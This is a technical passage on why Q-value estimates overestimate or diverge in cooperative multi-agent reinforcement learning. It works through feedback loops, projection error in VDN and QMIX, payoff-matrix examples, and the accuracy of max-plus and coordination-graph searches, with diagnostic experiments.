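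### A feedback loop with one shared parameter

Values can run away even if the learner fits every target perfectly. Suppose a single parameter w determines two values. Q_tot is w for the joint action just taken and 1.2w for the greedy joint action in the next state, so the next state's value is 1.2 times as sensitive to w. All rewards are 0, which makes 0 the correct w and any other w an error. At γ = 0.99 the target is

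y = 0.99 × 1.2w = 1.188w

Fitting the current value to this target sets w to 1.188w. The next state's value also depends on w, so it rises by the same factor and raises the next target. Each full refit multiplies the error by 1.188, so ten refits multiply it by about 5.6.

The example has no noise and only one action to choose from, so the Double DQN rule would change nothing. Learning can also diverge without noise when the function class cannot represent the right values. A target network only changes how fast the error grows. If the learner fits its targets fully between copies, it refits once per copy, so with a copy every 800 episodes the error takes 8,000 episodes to grow 5.6-fold. van Hasselt and colleagues found the same delay in an older and more extreme example, where the two values are w and 2w and the error can grow whenever γ exceeds 1/2.

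The maximum's own bias can start the process. If the maximum is too high by a constant c at each backup, each target gains 0.99c of error after discounting. Starting from zero error, the values are 24c too high after ten rounds with feedback, compared with 9.5c without it. Early in training, a twofold or threefold difference is easy to mistake for noisier estimates. After fifty rounds, the error with feedback is hundreds of times larger than the error without it.

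Training on data from the next state can break the loop. Suppose the episode ends right after the next state, with a reward of 0. Training on that last step pulls 1.2w towards 0, and one such update for every seven on the earlier step is enough to shrink the error. The error can grow when the learner keeps using a value in its targets but seldom trains on it. This combination of bootstrapping, shared parameters and data from other policies is the "deadly triad" in van Hasselt and colleagues' title. In a team, the older policies that filled the replay buffer may have rarely taken the current greedy joint action.

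Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, generalised this argument to neural networks. Let φ(s, u) be the list of derivatives of the value at (s, u) with respect to every parameter. A small gradient step on (s, u) changes the value at another point in proportion to the dot product of the two lists. For one transition, the gap between target and estimate therefore widens if

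γ φ(s′, u*) · φ(s, u) > φ(s, u) · φ(s, u)

In the one-parameter example, the two lists are 1.2 and 1, so the condition is 1.188 > 1. With many transitions, each side becomes a matrix with one entry for each pair of transitions. The values diverge if the left matrix minus the right one has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue of this difference the self-excite eigenvalue measure, or SEEM.

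They tested SEEM on single agents that learned from fixed datasets. When they varied γ, the runs with a positive SEEM were those whose values eventually passed a million. In a run with plain gradient descent, they fitted a line to the inverse of the error between steps 450 and 500 and correctly predicted that training would collapse at step 605. Their theory leaves out target networks and assumes that the greedy actions have stopped changing. They also expect new data to disrupt its predictions, so when QMIX trains online, a positive SEEM is better used as a warning than as a forecast.

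Chen and colleagues described a milder loop in single-agent Q-learning. Their networks have a shared encoder and a separate output for each action, so raising the value of an action in one state also raises it in similar states. After a rewarded action a, the next state usually looks much like the current one. The value of a rises there too, the maximum selects a again, and the target becomes r + γQ(s′, a). If the two values move together, repeated training on this transition gives

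Q_(k+1) = r + γQ_k

which approaches r/(1 − γ), as if the reward came at every step for ever. In the Atari game *Alien*, they found that the greedy next action matched the previous action far more often than the 1.8 times per batch of 32 that chance would give with 18 actions. Part of this could be good play, since moving on in the same direction is often right.

The two loops differ only in how strongly the next state's value responds to the current value. In Chen and colleagues' case, both change by the same amount, and discounting keeps the total finite. Growth becomes unbounded when the next state's value changes by 1/γ or more for each unit change in the current value. The bounded loop may still not trigger the reward-based alarm, because a reward of 1 takes the value towards 100, the highest value the alarm permits.

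### What one gradient step adds

Yang and colleagues' theorem isolates the mixing network's part in a single update. Let g_i be agent i's mixing gradient. If the values are correct but the target is too high by Δy, one step with learning rate α gives

increase in Q_tot ≈ 2αΔy Σ g_i²

The 2 comes from differentiating the squared error. One factor of g_i comes from passing the error back to the utility, and the other from passing the changed utility forward. The calculation holds the mixing weights fixed and ignores curvature.

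Whether this increase is harmful depends on its size relative to Δy. The step takes Q_tot past the inflated target only if 2αΣg_i² exceeds 1. With the learning rate of 0.0005 that Pan and colleagues used, the sum of squares has to exceed 1,000. For five agents with mixing gradients of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 14.5, so one step closes 1.45% of the distance to the target. If every gradient is ten times as large, the sum is 1,450 and one step overshoots the target by 45% of that distance. Repeated steps towards the same target still converge, because each one leaves less than half of the previous error. At twelve times the original gradients, the sum is 2,088 and each step leaves an error slightly larger than the one before.

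These thresholds hold for plain gradient descent. Pan and colleagues used RMSprop, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the exact thresholds for their runs would differ. More importantly, the theorem does not describe how the step changes the next target, so it proves amplification under the stated conditions but not divergence.

The same calculation can be carried on to the next state. Let g_i′ be agent i's mixing gradient there, and let ρ_i be the change in its greedy utility there when the trained utility rises by one unit. The step then raises the next state's value by about 2αΔy Σ g_i g_i′ρ_i. Dividing by the increase in the current value gives the response of the next state's value:

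Σ g_i g_i′ρ_i / Σ g_i²

If the utilities move together (ρ_i = 1) and the mixing gradients are 20% larger in the next state, the response is 1.2, as in the one-parameter example. For VDN, the response is the average of the ρ_i, so values can run away only if training raises the next state's greedy utilities more than the trained ones. QMIX's response can also exceed 1/γ because its mixing gradients vary between states.

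Yang and colleagues showed that an agent's mixing gradient in QMIX never falls when that agent's utility rises, because the slope of the mixing network's activation function increases from near 0 to 1 as its input grows. In any given state, the greedy joint action therefore has mixing gradients at least as large as those of any other joint action. This is unhelpful because targets always use greedy joint actions, while the stored joint actions include exploratory choices. The slope never exceeds 1, so the gradients can grow without limit only if the mixing weights also increase, as they did in predator-prey.

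This ratio is a better diagnostic than the size of the gradients. Doubling every mixing gradient in both states leaves the ratio unchanged, which suggests another reason why penalising gradient size did not stop the explosion. A builder can estimate the ratio without computing any ρ_i by taking a small trial step on one stored transition, recording how much the online network's value changes for the trained joint action and for the next greedy one, and then undoing the step. If γ times the second change regularly exceeds the first, the target is moving away faster than the estimate approaches it. Testing a single transition leaves out interactions within a batch, which SEEM would include, but the test takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training.

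### Experiments that separate the causes

Freezing the target network is a simple way to tell bad fitting from feedback. With the targets fixed, Q_tot should settle near them. If it keeps growing or its oscillations widen, the steps are too large, and a lower learning rate is the first thing to try. If it settles and climbs again only when target updates resume, the growth depends on those updates.

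The builder can test the mixing network by replacing it with a plain sum and changing nothing else. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) reports this comparison on a two-agent simulated ant task, using a fixed dataset of expert behaviour, which ruled out exploration and changing data as causes. With a monotonic mixing network, the values grew exponentially and the loss rose by several orders of magnitude in every seed. With a sum, or with a separate value network for each agent, the values and loss stayed bounded. The learner has no explicit maximum because a trained policy chooses the next actions, but that policy learns to choose actions with high estimates, so it still maximizes approximately.

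The size of the mixing gradients does not by itself determine when values begin to diverge. Lee and colleagues explained the divergence with the condition that updates amplify errors if γ times the norm of the gradient vector exceeds 1. For VDN with two agents, this vector is (1, 1), with norm 1.41, so the condition holds at any γ above 0.71, yet VDN remained stable in their experiment. The comparison with VDN is still good evidence that the mixing network caused the divergence.

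A third experiment removes the maximum from the target by replacing the greedy joint action with the one the team actually took in the next state. The learner then estimates the value of the policies that filled the buffer. If the values stop growing, the growth depended on greedy selection, either because the maximum is biased or because the greedy joint actions had too little data. If they keep growing, a less biased maximum will not be enough, and the builder should check the parameters that the current and next states share.

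## Checking whether the value function can represent the right maximum

Targets can be wrong even when a learner has perfect data. Suppose it is given the expected reward of every joint action, visits all of them equally often and minimises its loss exactly. If no function in its class matches the targets, it learns the closest one, whose maximum may be too low, too high or at the wrong joint action. This caused VDN's error in State 2B, and it can also make values grow without limit.

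### Learning as targets followed by a projection

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, analysed an idealised QMIX that repeats two steps. It first computes the expected bootstrapped target y(s, u) for every joint action in every state. It then replaces Q_tot with the function q in its class that minimises

Σ_u (y(s, u) − q(s, u))²

The second step is a projection, and the remaining difference is the projection error. The expectation removes the noise in rewards and transitions, and the sum covers every joint action, so neither noise nor poor exploration can explain a failure. The class contains every monotonic function of the utilities, which is more than QMIX's network can represent. In real training, the loss also weights each joint action in proportion to how often it occurs in the replay buffer.

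For additive decomposition, the projection has a simple formula. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, proved that if the agents chose their actions independently in each state, the best additive fit is

Q_tot(s, u) = Σ_i E[y | u_i] − (n − 1) E[y]

Here E[y | u_i] is the average target in that state when agent i plays u_i, and E[y] is the average target over all the data from that state. An action therefore gets a high value if its average target was high given the teammates' actions in the data. If the teammates' behaviour in the data changes, the best fit changes too, even though the true values stay the same.

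### Two payoff matrices

The standard example is a one-step game from the QTRAN paper, in which the targets are simply the payoffs:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

With uniform data, A averages −5.33 for each agent, B and C each average −4, and the overall average is −4.44. The additive fit therefore values (A, A) at −6.22 and (B, B) at −3.56, so the agents avoid A, and the estimated maximum is 11.56 below the true maximum of 8. If a teammate plays A a fraction p of the time and otherwise plays B or C, A averages 20p − 12 and B averages −12p. A has the higher average only when p exceeds 37.5%, but p is 33.3% in uniform data.

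QMIX's failure on this payoff matrix is less clearly a limit of representation than the literature suggests. A function equal to 8 at (A, A) and −6 everywhere else is monotonic and has the right maximum, and QMIX's network can approximate it as closely as desired. Its squared error is 288. Rashid and colleagues gave QMIX's best fit as the payoff matrix with the 8 replaced by −12, which has an error of 400 and puts the maximum of 0 in the wrong place. When Wang and colleagues trained QMIX on this game, it learned about −8 for the whole first row and column and 0 elsewhere, so it also chose wrongly, with an error of 320. Trained QMIX therefore failed on this matrix because gradient descent stopped at an inferior fit. Wang and colleagues still got −8 after enlarging the network to about as many parameters as QPLEX.

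The projection itself does fail if the best payoff is slightly smaller. With 6 in place of 8, the best fit that ranks (A, A) first still has an error of 288, but the one that ranks it last has only 259.2. The change happens at a payoff of about 6.97, and near that point small errors have large effects. Raising the payoff from 6.9 to 7.0 moves the maximum of the best fit from 0 to 7. (Giving good joint actions more weight in the loss moves this point.)

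Rashid and colleagues used a smaller matrix to show that the idealised QMIX operator is not a contraction. A contraction brings any two sets of values closer together by at least a fixed factor, which guarantees that repeated updates converge to a single answer. Computing exact targets is a contraction with factor γ. In their matrix, two agents earn 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. One best monotonic fit gives 1 to (A, A) and 1/3 to the other three joint actions, and another gives 1 to (B, B) and 1/3 to the rest. Both have a squared error of 2/3, so the same targets can lead to two different results. The ambiguity does no harm in this game because both fits have the correct maximum value, at a joint action that earns 1.

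Values do not always diverge when an operator is not a contraction. For any given ranking of each agent's actions, the best monotonic fit averages groups of targets, so it stays between the smallest and largest targets. It can therefore underestimate the maximum but not overestimate it. If rewards are at most R in size and values start at 0, the values in idealised QMIX stay within ±R/(1 − γ). Additive fits can go outside the range of their targets, so this argument does not bound their values.

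### Redundant components

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a maintenance game in which an additive fit overstates the maximum. Two components have failed, and one working component is enough to run the system. Each agent either repairs its own component or does nothing. Suppose the repairs cost 1 and 2, and a system failure costs 20:

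| Joint action | Payoff | Best additive fit | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither repairs | −20 | −15 | −20 |
| Only agent 1 repairs | −1 | −6 | −2 |
| Only agent 2 repairs | −2 | −7 | −2 |
| Both repair | −3 | 2 | −2 |

With the additive fit, both agents repair and the predicted value is 2, although every outcome is a cost. The maximum is 3 too high even without noise. Bhustali and colleagues proved that VDN repairs both components whenever the failure cost is large relative to the repair costs. They also proved that no monotonic function can reproduce these payoffs, because repairing is better than doing nothing only if the other agent does nothing. In this example, the best monotonic fit gives the same value to all three joint actions that include a repair, so whether one agent repairs or both do depends on the tie-breaking rule.

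QMIX's standard network does worse than the best monotonic fit. Because its activation function gets steeper as utilities rise, agent 1's switch to its higher-utility action never reduces what a switch by agent 2 adds. The network can thus represent actions that reinforce each other, as in State 2B, but not actions that substitute for each other. Here agent 2's repair adds 18 if agent 1 does nothing and subtracts 2 if agent 1 repairs. The closest the network can get is to make the two gains equal, which is the additive fit. (Reversing one agent's ranking avoids this constraint but raises the squared error from 100 to 162.)

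Bhustali and colleagues also trained teams to maintain four deteriorating components, and varied how many had to work for the system to run. They compared the cost of each method's best policy over ten runs with that of a near-optimal central planner. The table shows the extra cost for VDN, QMIX and a single Double DQN learner over all joint actions:

| Components needed | Joint learner | VDN | QMIX |
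|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.4% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 of 4 | 2.2% | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| 1 of 4 | 0.8% | 15.4% | 12.5% |

The pattern fits the small game, but decomposition is probably not the only cause. The joint learner acts on information about all four components, whereas each VDN or QMIX agent uses only information about its own. Actor-critic methods that share this restriction but do not decompose a joint value also had extra costs, of 6.3% to 14.9% in the most redundant system.

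### A task in which additive values diverge

Once an additive fit can exceed every target, bootstrapping can carry the excess into later targets. Wang and colleagues built a task with two agents, two actions and two states, which both agents observe fully. In the live state, (A, A) gives a reward of 1 and every other joint action gives 0. (B, B) sends the team to a dead state, where the reward is always 0, while the other joint actions keep it in the live state. The best policy is to keep playing (A, A), which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

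Let V be the learner's maximum in the live state, and suppose the dead state already has its correct value of 0. The targets for (A, A), (A, B), (B, A) and (B, B) are then 1 + γV, γV, γV and 0. With uniform data, the average target when an agent plays A is 1/2 + γV, and the overall average is (1 + 3γV)/4. The formula for the additive fit gives (A, A) a new value of

2(1/2 + γV) − (1 + 3γV)/4 = 3/4 + (5/4)γV

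The low target for (B, B) makes A look valuable for each agent separately, and the sum counts that advantage twice. If γ exceeds 4/5, each round multiplies the existing value by more than 1. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 1.2375, so an estimate that starts at 0 passes the true value of 100 after 17 rounds and reaches about 134,000 after 50. Below 4/5 the estimates converge, but they can still be far too high. At γ = 0.7 they settle at 6 instead of the true 3.33.

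The proof covers every starting point. The dead state's initial value shrinks by a factor of γ each round, so its influence fades. If V starts far below zero, (B, B) becomes the greedy joint action, with a fitted value of (γV − 1)/4. This raises V above about −1 within a few rounds, and then (A, A) is greedy again and the growth begins.

This is the same feedback loop as in the earlier one-parameter example, with a response of 1.25 instead of 1.2. More training on the next state could break the loop in that example, but here the learner already trains equally on every joint action in both states. The Double DQN rule does not help either, because both networks select (A, A) once the growth has started.

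In experiments on this task, VDN's values diverged, but those of QPLEX and QTRAN did not. When Wang and colleagues used data in which the agents' actions were correlated, VDN and QMIX still diverged unless the agents always chose the same action. That exception removes the mixed joint actions and makes the task a single-agent one.

QMIX diverges even though these targets are monotonic. A is the better action for each agent whatever the other does, so the idealised projection would fit the targets exactly and converge to 100. The standard network cannot fit them because one agent's switch from B to A adds γV if the other plays B but only 1 if the other plays A. Once γV exceeds 1, the network's best fit is again the additive one, and the values grow by the same factor. Wang and colleagues suspected the linear part of the activation function. Replacing that function with tanh, whose slope falls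 at high inputs, stopped the divergence in this case without a move to a wider family of decompositions.

### Why nearly on-policy data helps

The loop weakens if most of the data comes from the greedy policy. Suppose each agent departs from A with probability e, independently of the other. The additive fit then gives

V_new = 1 − e² + γ(1 + e²)V

The excess growth comes from e², the share of data in which both agents play B. Values converge if e² < (1 − γ)/γ, which at γ = 0.99 means e below about 0.1. Under ε-greedy exploration, an agent picks a random action with probability ε, so with two actions e is ε/2:

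| ε | Growth factor per round | Value of the live state (correct: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9900 | 100.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.9906 | 106.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9925 | 132.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.9999 | 9,900 |
| 1 | 1.2375 | No limit |

A stable value can therefore be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues found training very stable in their runs at ε = 0.1 and 0.01, but according to the calculation, the limit at ε = 0.1 is a third too high.

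The general theorem covers any task in which observations reveal the state and the optimal policy is unique. In each round, the learner collects unlimited new data with its current ε-greedy policy. If ε is small enough, the update has a fixed point whose greedy policy is optimal. The proof considers the set of values that are close to the optimal ones and whose greedy policy is optimal. Nearly on-policy data makes the fit accurate for the optimal joint action, so an update maps this set into itself. The fixed point then follows from Brouwer's theorem, which says that a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself leaves some point unchanged.

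The result is local, so it does not show that a learner starting elsewhere will reach the region. Other fixed points with worse policies can also exist. In the 3×3 game, suppose both agents currently play B and explore rarely. Almost every time one agent tries A, its teammate plays B and the reward is −12, so both keep playing B. If they start at (A, A), the same rule keeps them there.

The theorem is also of little use for judging how much exploration is safe. In the two-state task at γ = 0.99, its sufficient condition limits e to about one in twenty million, whereas the direct calculation allows nearly one in ten. A replay buffer also breaks the assumptions, because it holds data from older policies that explored more. In common StarCraft settings, ε falls from 1 to 0.05, so the early data is close to uniform.

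### Convergence with the full IGM class

If the class contains every joint value function that satisfies IGM, there is no projection error, because Q_tot can equal any table of targets exactly. Giving each agent a utility of 1 for its part of the best joint action and 0 for its other actions makes the agents' separate choices match the table's maximum, with ties broken by a fixed order. An update then only computes exact targets, so it is a contraction with factor γ.

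Wang and colleagues concluded that fitted Q-learning with this class converges to the optimal values from any starting point. After k rounds, the largest error is at most γᵏ times its initial value. At γ = 0.99, halving that bound takes 69 rounds. If each copy of the target network counts as a round and copies are 200 episodes apart, that is 13,800 episodes.

The theorem assumes that the learner fits the expected targets exactly at every round, that the data include every joint action in every situation, and that each agent's observation reveals the underlying state. The proportions of the data do not matter, although they do for additive fits. Real learners violate all three assumptions to some degree. They take a limited number of gradient steps on sampled targets, and in a five-marine battle they will never see most of the 248,832 joint actions in any given state.

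Training may not find the right value function even when the class is wide enough to include it. QPLEX and QTRAN both learned the 3×3 payoffs almost perfectly, with values of 7.98 and 8.00 for (A, A). But Rashid and colleagues found that QPLEX failed on a predator-prey task with eight agents, where the team lost 2 points whenever an agent tried to capture prey alone. QTRAN solved the task, though more slowly than their own weighted methods.

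Wang and colleagues used nine SMAC maps to test whether a wider class of value functions helps when the data is fixed. They trained VDN online and stored all 20,000 to 50,000 episodes per map. They then trained VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX on this data alone, running each method six times per map. They also gave each agent the full state, to approximate the theorem's assumption about observations. QPLEX and QTRAN did best overall. Offline VDN did poorly, even though the online VDN teams that produced the data had won between 61.7% and 99.6% of their test battles.

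A larger VDN network helped on easy maps such as 2s3z but not much on harder ones, and extra parameters did little for QMIX. Network size is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison is still only indirect evidence for the theory, because win rates do not reveal whether VDN's values diverged or merely ranked actions wrongly. The methods also differ in more than their function class, and the stored data cannot cover every joint action. (Conservative offline methods deal with that gap by holding down the values of poorly covered actions.)

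The theorem is compatible with the large overestimation that Pan and colleagues measured in QPLEX. It excludes noise by using expected targets and exact fits, but noise can still bias the maximum upward in a wider function class. If that bias stays roughly constant, the accumulated error can be large but is bounded, which would explain why QMIX's values exploded in predator-prey and QPLEX's did not. This explanation is unproven because the network also shares parameters across states, which can cause errors that the theorem leaves out.

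### Separating projection error from noise

A builder can measure the two errors separately in a copy of the task small enough to list every state and joint action, for example with two agents and three actions each. Value iteration on the full joint table gives the optimal values and hence exact targets. The builder fits the value function to these targets, once with equal weights and once with the frequencies found in the replay buffer. The next step is to add random errors with mean zero to the targets, refit many times and average the resulting maxima. The total error in the maximum then splits into two parts:

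average noisy maximum − true maximum = (noise-free maximum − true maximum) + (average noisy maximum − noise-free maximum)

The first bracketed term comes from the function class or the optimiser, and the second from noise. For VDN, the first term is +3 in the repair game and −11.56 in the 3×3 game, so lowering all targets would reduce the error in one game and increase it in the other. Using more data per update can shrink the second term but doesn't change the first.

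If the first bracket is large, comparing the loss with the lowest possible loss shows whether the optimiser failed to reach the minimum. The additive formula gives that minimum for VDN when the weights are equal. For monotonic functions, isotonic regression, a standard method, finds the best fit for one ranking of each agent's actions, and two agents with three actions each have only 36 combinations of strict rankings to try. In the 3×3 game, this would show that QMIX's error is 320 when 288 is possible. The builder should also run the noise-free version for many rounds with the learner's own maximum in the targets, because a single fit cannot show growth like that in the two-state task.

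If the simulator can return to a stored state, the builder can run a rougher check on the full task. The builder picks two agents, fixes the other agents' first actions at their greedy choices, and estimates the return for every pair of actions the two can take. With 12 actions each, there are 144 pairs, and each estimate averages enough rollouts to make the noise small. An additive fit is exact for these pairs only if the gain from changing one agent's action is the same whatever the other does. A monotonic fit only requires that the gain never change sign. QMIX's standard network also requires that the gain from a better action not shrink when the other agent switches to a better action.

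## Finding the best joint action by search

VDN and QMIX get the joint maximum from the agents' separate best actions because their function classes satisfy IGM. A learner without that restriction can represent tasks on which both methods fail, but it must search for the maximum at every stored step. If the search misses the maximum, the target is too low, whereas noise in the estimates makes the target too high.

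### Pairwise coordination graphs

A coordination graph has one node per agent and an edge between any two agents whose actions the learner values jointly. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, combined such graphs with deep Q-learning in a method called DCG. Leaving out the state and histories, the joint value is

Q_tot(u) = Σ_i Q_i(u_i) + Σ_(i,j) Q_ij(u_i, u_j)

Q_ij is a learned payoff for each pair of actions that agents i and j can take. (DCG also divides the first sum by the number of agents and the second by the number of edges.) Without edges, the formula is VDN. With two agents and one edge, it can represent any payoff matrix, including those of the 3×3 game and the repair game. Pairwise payoffs cannot exactly represent a reward that the team earns only when three agents act together.

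For eight agents with six actions each, a fully connected graph has 28 edges, and the learner computes about 1.7 million joint values from 48 utilities and 1,008 payoffs. One network produces all the payoffs, so experience with one pair helps train the others. However, an agent's best action depends on what its neighbours do, so the agents cannot maximize separately.

### Max-plus message passing

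DCG searches with max-plus, an algorithm in which neighbouring agents exchange messages. (Many papers use the equivalent Max-Sum.) The message from agent i to agent j contains one number for each action of j:

μ_ij(u_j) = max over u_i of [Q_i(u_i) + Q_ij(u_i, u_j) + Σ_(k≠j) μ_ki(u_i)]

The sum runs over i's other neighbours. The message is the most that i's side of the graph can contribute if j plays u_j. After several rounds, each agent picks the action that maximises the sum of its own utility and its incoming messages.

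In a game from *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025), three agents stand in a line and each plays 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if all play 0 and 1.2 if all play 1. Suppose each neighbouring pair contributes 1 if both play 0, 0.6 if both play 1, and nothing if they differ. Agents 1 and 3 each send agent 2 the message (1, 0.6). Agent 2 adds these to get 2 for action 0 and 1.2 for action 1, so it plays 0. In the next round, it sends agent 1 the message (2, 1.2), which includes the value from agent 3's side of the line. Agent 1 therefore also plays 0, and so does agent 3.

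Improving one agent's action at a time can fail on the same game. If all three agents start at 1, any single switch lowers the total, so the search stops at 1.2, which is 0.8 below the true maximum. Böhmer and colleagues used this kind of search for a baseline with an unrestricted number of interacting agents. The baseline learned slowly and erratically. They suspected that the search was the cause, but the baseline's value function also had a different form.

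Ding and colleagues proposed that agents choose in a fixed order and see some of the earlier choices. They proved that if each agent sees the actions of every earlier agent that shares an edge with it or with a later agent, a policy is globally optimal when no agent can improve its response to any actions it might see. On the line, each agent needs to see only the previous agent's action, but in a fully connected graph it needs to see all the earlier ones.

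### Why cycles mislead the messages

Max-plus finds the exact maximum after enough rounds if the graph has no cycles. If it does have cycles, an agent's own preferences can travel around one and return to that agent as if they were new information from its neighbours.

Suppose three agents are all connected, and each pair earns 1 if its two actions differ. Agents 1, 2 and 3 also earn 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively for playing A instead of B. The best joint action is (A, A, B), worth 2.7. If all messages start at zero, max-plus selects (B, B, B) in the first round and (A, A, A) in the second, and keeps alternating between them. These are worth 0 and 0.9, so even the better one is 1.8 below the maximum.

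The messages solve a different problem, in which the cycle is unrolled into a tree containing several copies of each agent. Every pair of neighbours in the tree can choose different actions, because copies of the same agent may act differently. In the original cycle of three agents with two actions, at least one pair must choose the same action.

DCG has two safeguards. It subtracts the average from each message, which often makes the messages converge but cannot change which action has the highest total. It also computes Q_tot for the joint action selected in each round and keeps the best one. Keeping the best one matters if the learner damps its messages by mixing each new one with the previous one. In the example, when the old message has a weight of 0.3, max-plus selects (A, A, B) in the second round but switches to a different joint action in the third.

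### Graphs with an exact maximum

*Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) avoids cycles. Its method, SOP-CG, uses either a tree connecting all the agents or a set of separate pairs. On a tree, the search works inwards from the ends to one chosen agent, which picks its best action. The other agents then choose in turn on the way back out. The result is exact, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents and the square of the number of actions.

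A fully connected graph offers no such guarantee. Yang, Dong and colleagues proved that, with many actions per agent, guaranteeing even a small fraction of the best value is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time search therefore falls short of that fraction on some fully connected graphs.

A tree with 20 agents has only 19 of the 190 possible edges. To make up for this, SOP-CG chooses a new graph in every state, treating the choice as the action of an imaginary extra agent:

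y = r + γ max_G′ max_u′ Q_tot(s′, u′; G′)

The maximum over actions is exact for each tree, but a greedy procedure chooses the tree and may miss the best one. (For separate pairs, a matching algorithm makes both choices exact.)

Noise can also raise the target through the extra maximum. Twenty agents can form about 2.6 × 10²³ trees, although the trees' values share many terms and so have correlated errors. In response, Yang, Dong and colleagues changed the other side of the loss to use the highest value that any graph gives the stored joint action. Training this value towards y pushes down the estimate from whichever graph overestimates most. In their experiments, SOP-CG without this change was more likely to settle on poor strategies and sometimes collapsed on a pursuit task.

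### What search errors do to learning

Yang, Dong and colleagues measured how often Max-Sum misses the maximum on fully connected graphs with random payoffs, three actions per agent and between 2 and 18 agents. They ran 1,000 random seeds with 100 rounds of messages, far more than learners normally use, and compared the results with exhaustive search. As the number of agents grew, Max-Sum selected the best joint action less often, and the value of its selection fell further below the maximum.

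They then trained DCG and SOP-CG on a game with groups of three agents. In each episode, one group can play an action that carries a penalty of 0.5 per agent and gives the team a reward of 2.5 if all three take it, for a net gain of 1. SOP-CG achieved the full return of 1 with up to seven groups. DCG's returns were low with five or more groups, and its search accuracy also dropped sharply. The game lasts a single step, so the value targets contain no estimated maximum. The search can therefore only have hurt DCG through the actions it chose during data collection and the final test.

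A comparison on the Aloha task, which has ten agents with two actions each, isolates the effect of the search better. DCG used a fixed graph that matched the task's structure. Its best performance was similar to SOP-CG's with Max-Sum, but better than SOP-CG's when exhaustive search over the 1,024 joint actions replaced Max-Sum. The function class stayed the same, so the improvement came from the search, although the experiment does not show how much was due to better value targets and how much to better action selection.

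Exact search is not worthwhile if the graph leaves out important edges. Böhmer and colleagues tested eight agents in a predator-prey task that gave 10 points for a joint capture and subtracted 2 when an agent attempted a capture alone. Fully connected DCG solved the task with every random seed, while the line and star graphs failed completely with some seeds, even though their maxima were exact. On a sensor task with 15 agents, however, Yang, Dong and colleagues found that a line did much better than the full graph. The line happens to connect most of the neighbouring sensors that need to cooperate in that task.

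Some methods train a neural network to learn the coordination. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the explicit search with attention and a graph network. *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2025) trains evolving graphs together with the values, and reports better coordination than several earlier graph-based methods. Both methods still pass information between agents along a graph. When a network replaces the search, however, a failure to find the best joint action becomes a fitting error, which is harder to measure than a failure to find the maximum of a known sum.

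### Sampled maxima for continuous actions

A robot joint can apply any force within a range, so an agent that controls it has no finite list of actions to compare. *FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) extends QMIX to such tasks with a baseline called COMIX. COMIX keeps the monotonic mixing network, so each agent can still maximize its own utility separately, but must now search for the maximum.

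COMIX uses the cross-entropy method to search for the best joint action. Each agent draws 64 actions from a normal distribution, squashes them into the permitted range, and scores them with its utility function. It then fits a new normal distribution to the best six, draws another 64 actions, and takes the best of those. Peng and colleagues found that two rounds were enough.

Sampling for each agent separately makes the search feasible. With 64 independent draws, an agent has a 99.9% chance of drawing at least one action from the best tenth of the distribution, even without the second round. A randomly drawn joint action for five agents has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in the best tenth for all of them. The mixing network still affects how much a miss lowers Q_tot, because the drop is roughly each agent's shortfall times its mixing gradient, summed over the agents.

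Peng and colleagues compared COMIX with FACMAC, which has the same kind of mixing network but trains a policy to choose the actions. The two performed similarly on a continuous predator-prey task and on simulated robots whose joints were divided among several agents. Peng and colleagues concluded that splitting up the joint value mattered more on these tasks than the choice of algorithm. This does not show that COMIX's search was accurate, because FACMAC's policy is also an approximate maximizer. The search also gets harder as each agent controls more joints. With two joints, 64 samples are equivalent to an 8-by-8 grid, but in one humanoid task an agent controlled nine joints, and 64 samples are then equivalent to a grid with fewer than two points per dimension.

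### When search error offsets noise

Suppose 100,000 joint actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. An exhaustive search for the highest estimate returns about 4.4 on average, while a search of only 100 random joint actions returns about 2.5. The limited search's result is about 1.9 lower on average, which puts it closer to the true value of 0.

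If one joint action has a true value of 10, the exhaustive search finds it and returns about 10. The random search has a 0.1% chance of including it and still returns about 2.5, so its target is 7.5 too low. If the best joint action is worth 2.5, the random search appears unbiased even though it almost never finds that action. An average bias near zero is therefore not evidence of a good search. A better search can make targets worse, because it finds more of the estimates that are too high by chance.

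Some shortcuts raise the target instead. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) train a separate value for each pair of agents, with a target that includes that pair's own maximum, and use Max-Sum only to select the team's actions. The pairwise maxima add up to at least the joint maximum, because an agent may play different actions in different pairs. For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 earn 1 if agent 2 plays 0, and agents 2 and 3 earn 1 if agent 2 plays 1. The separate maxima add up to 2, but the team can earn only 1. The targets are too high even though Max-Sum would be exact on this graph, which is a line.

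### How far missed maxima can lower the values

If a search always returns the value of a joint action within ε of the maximum, its errors accumulate in the same way as a constant bias. Compared with a learner that searches exactly and starts from the same values, a learner that fits each target exactly can then fall short by at most

γε/(1 − γ)

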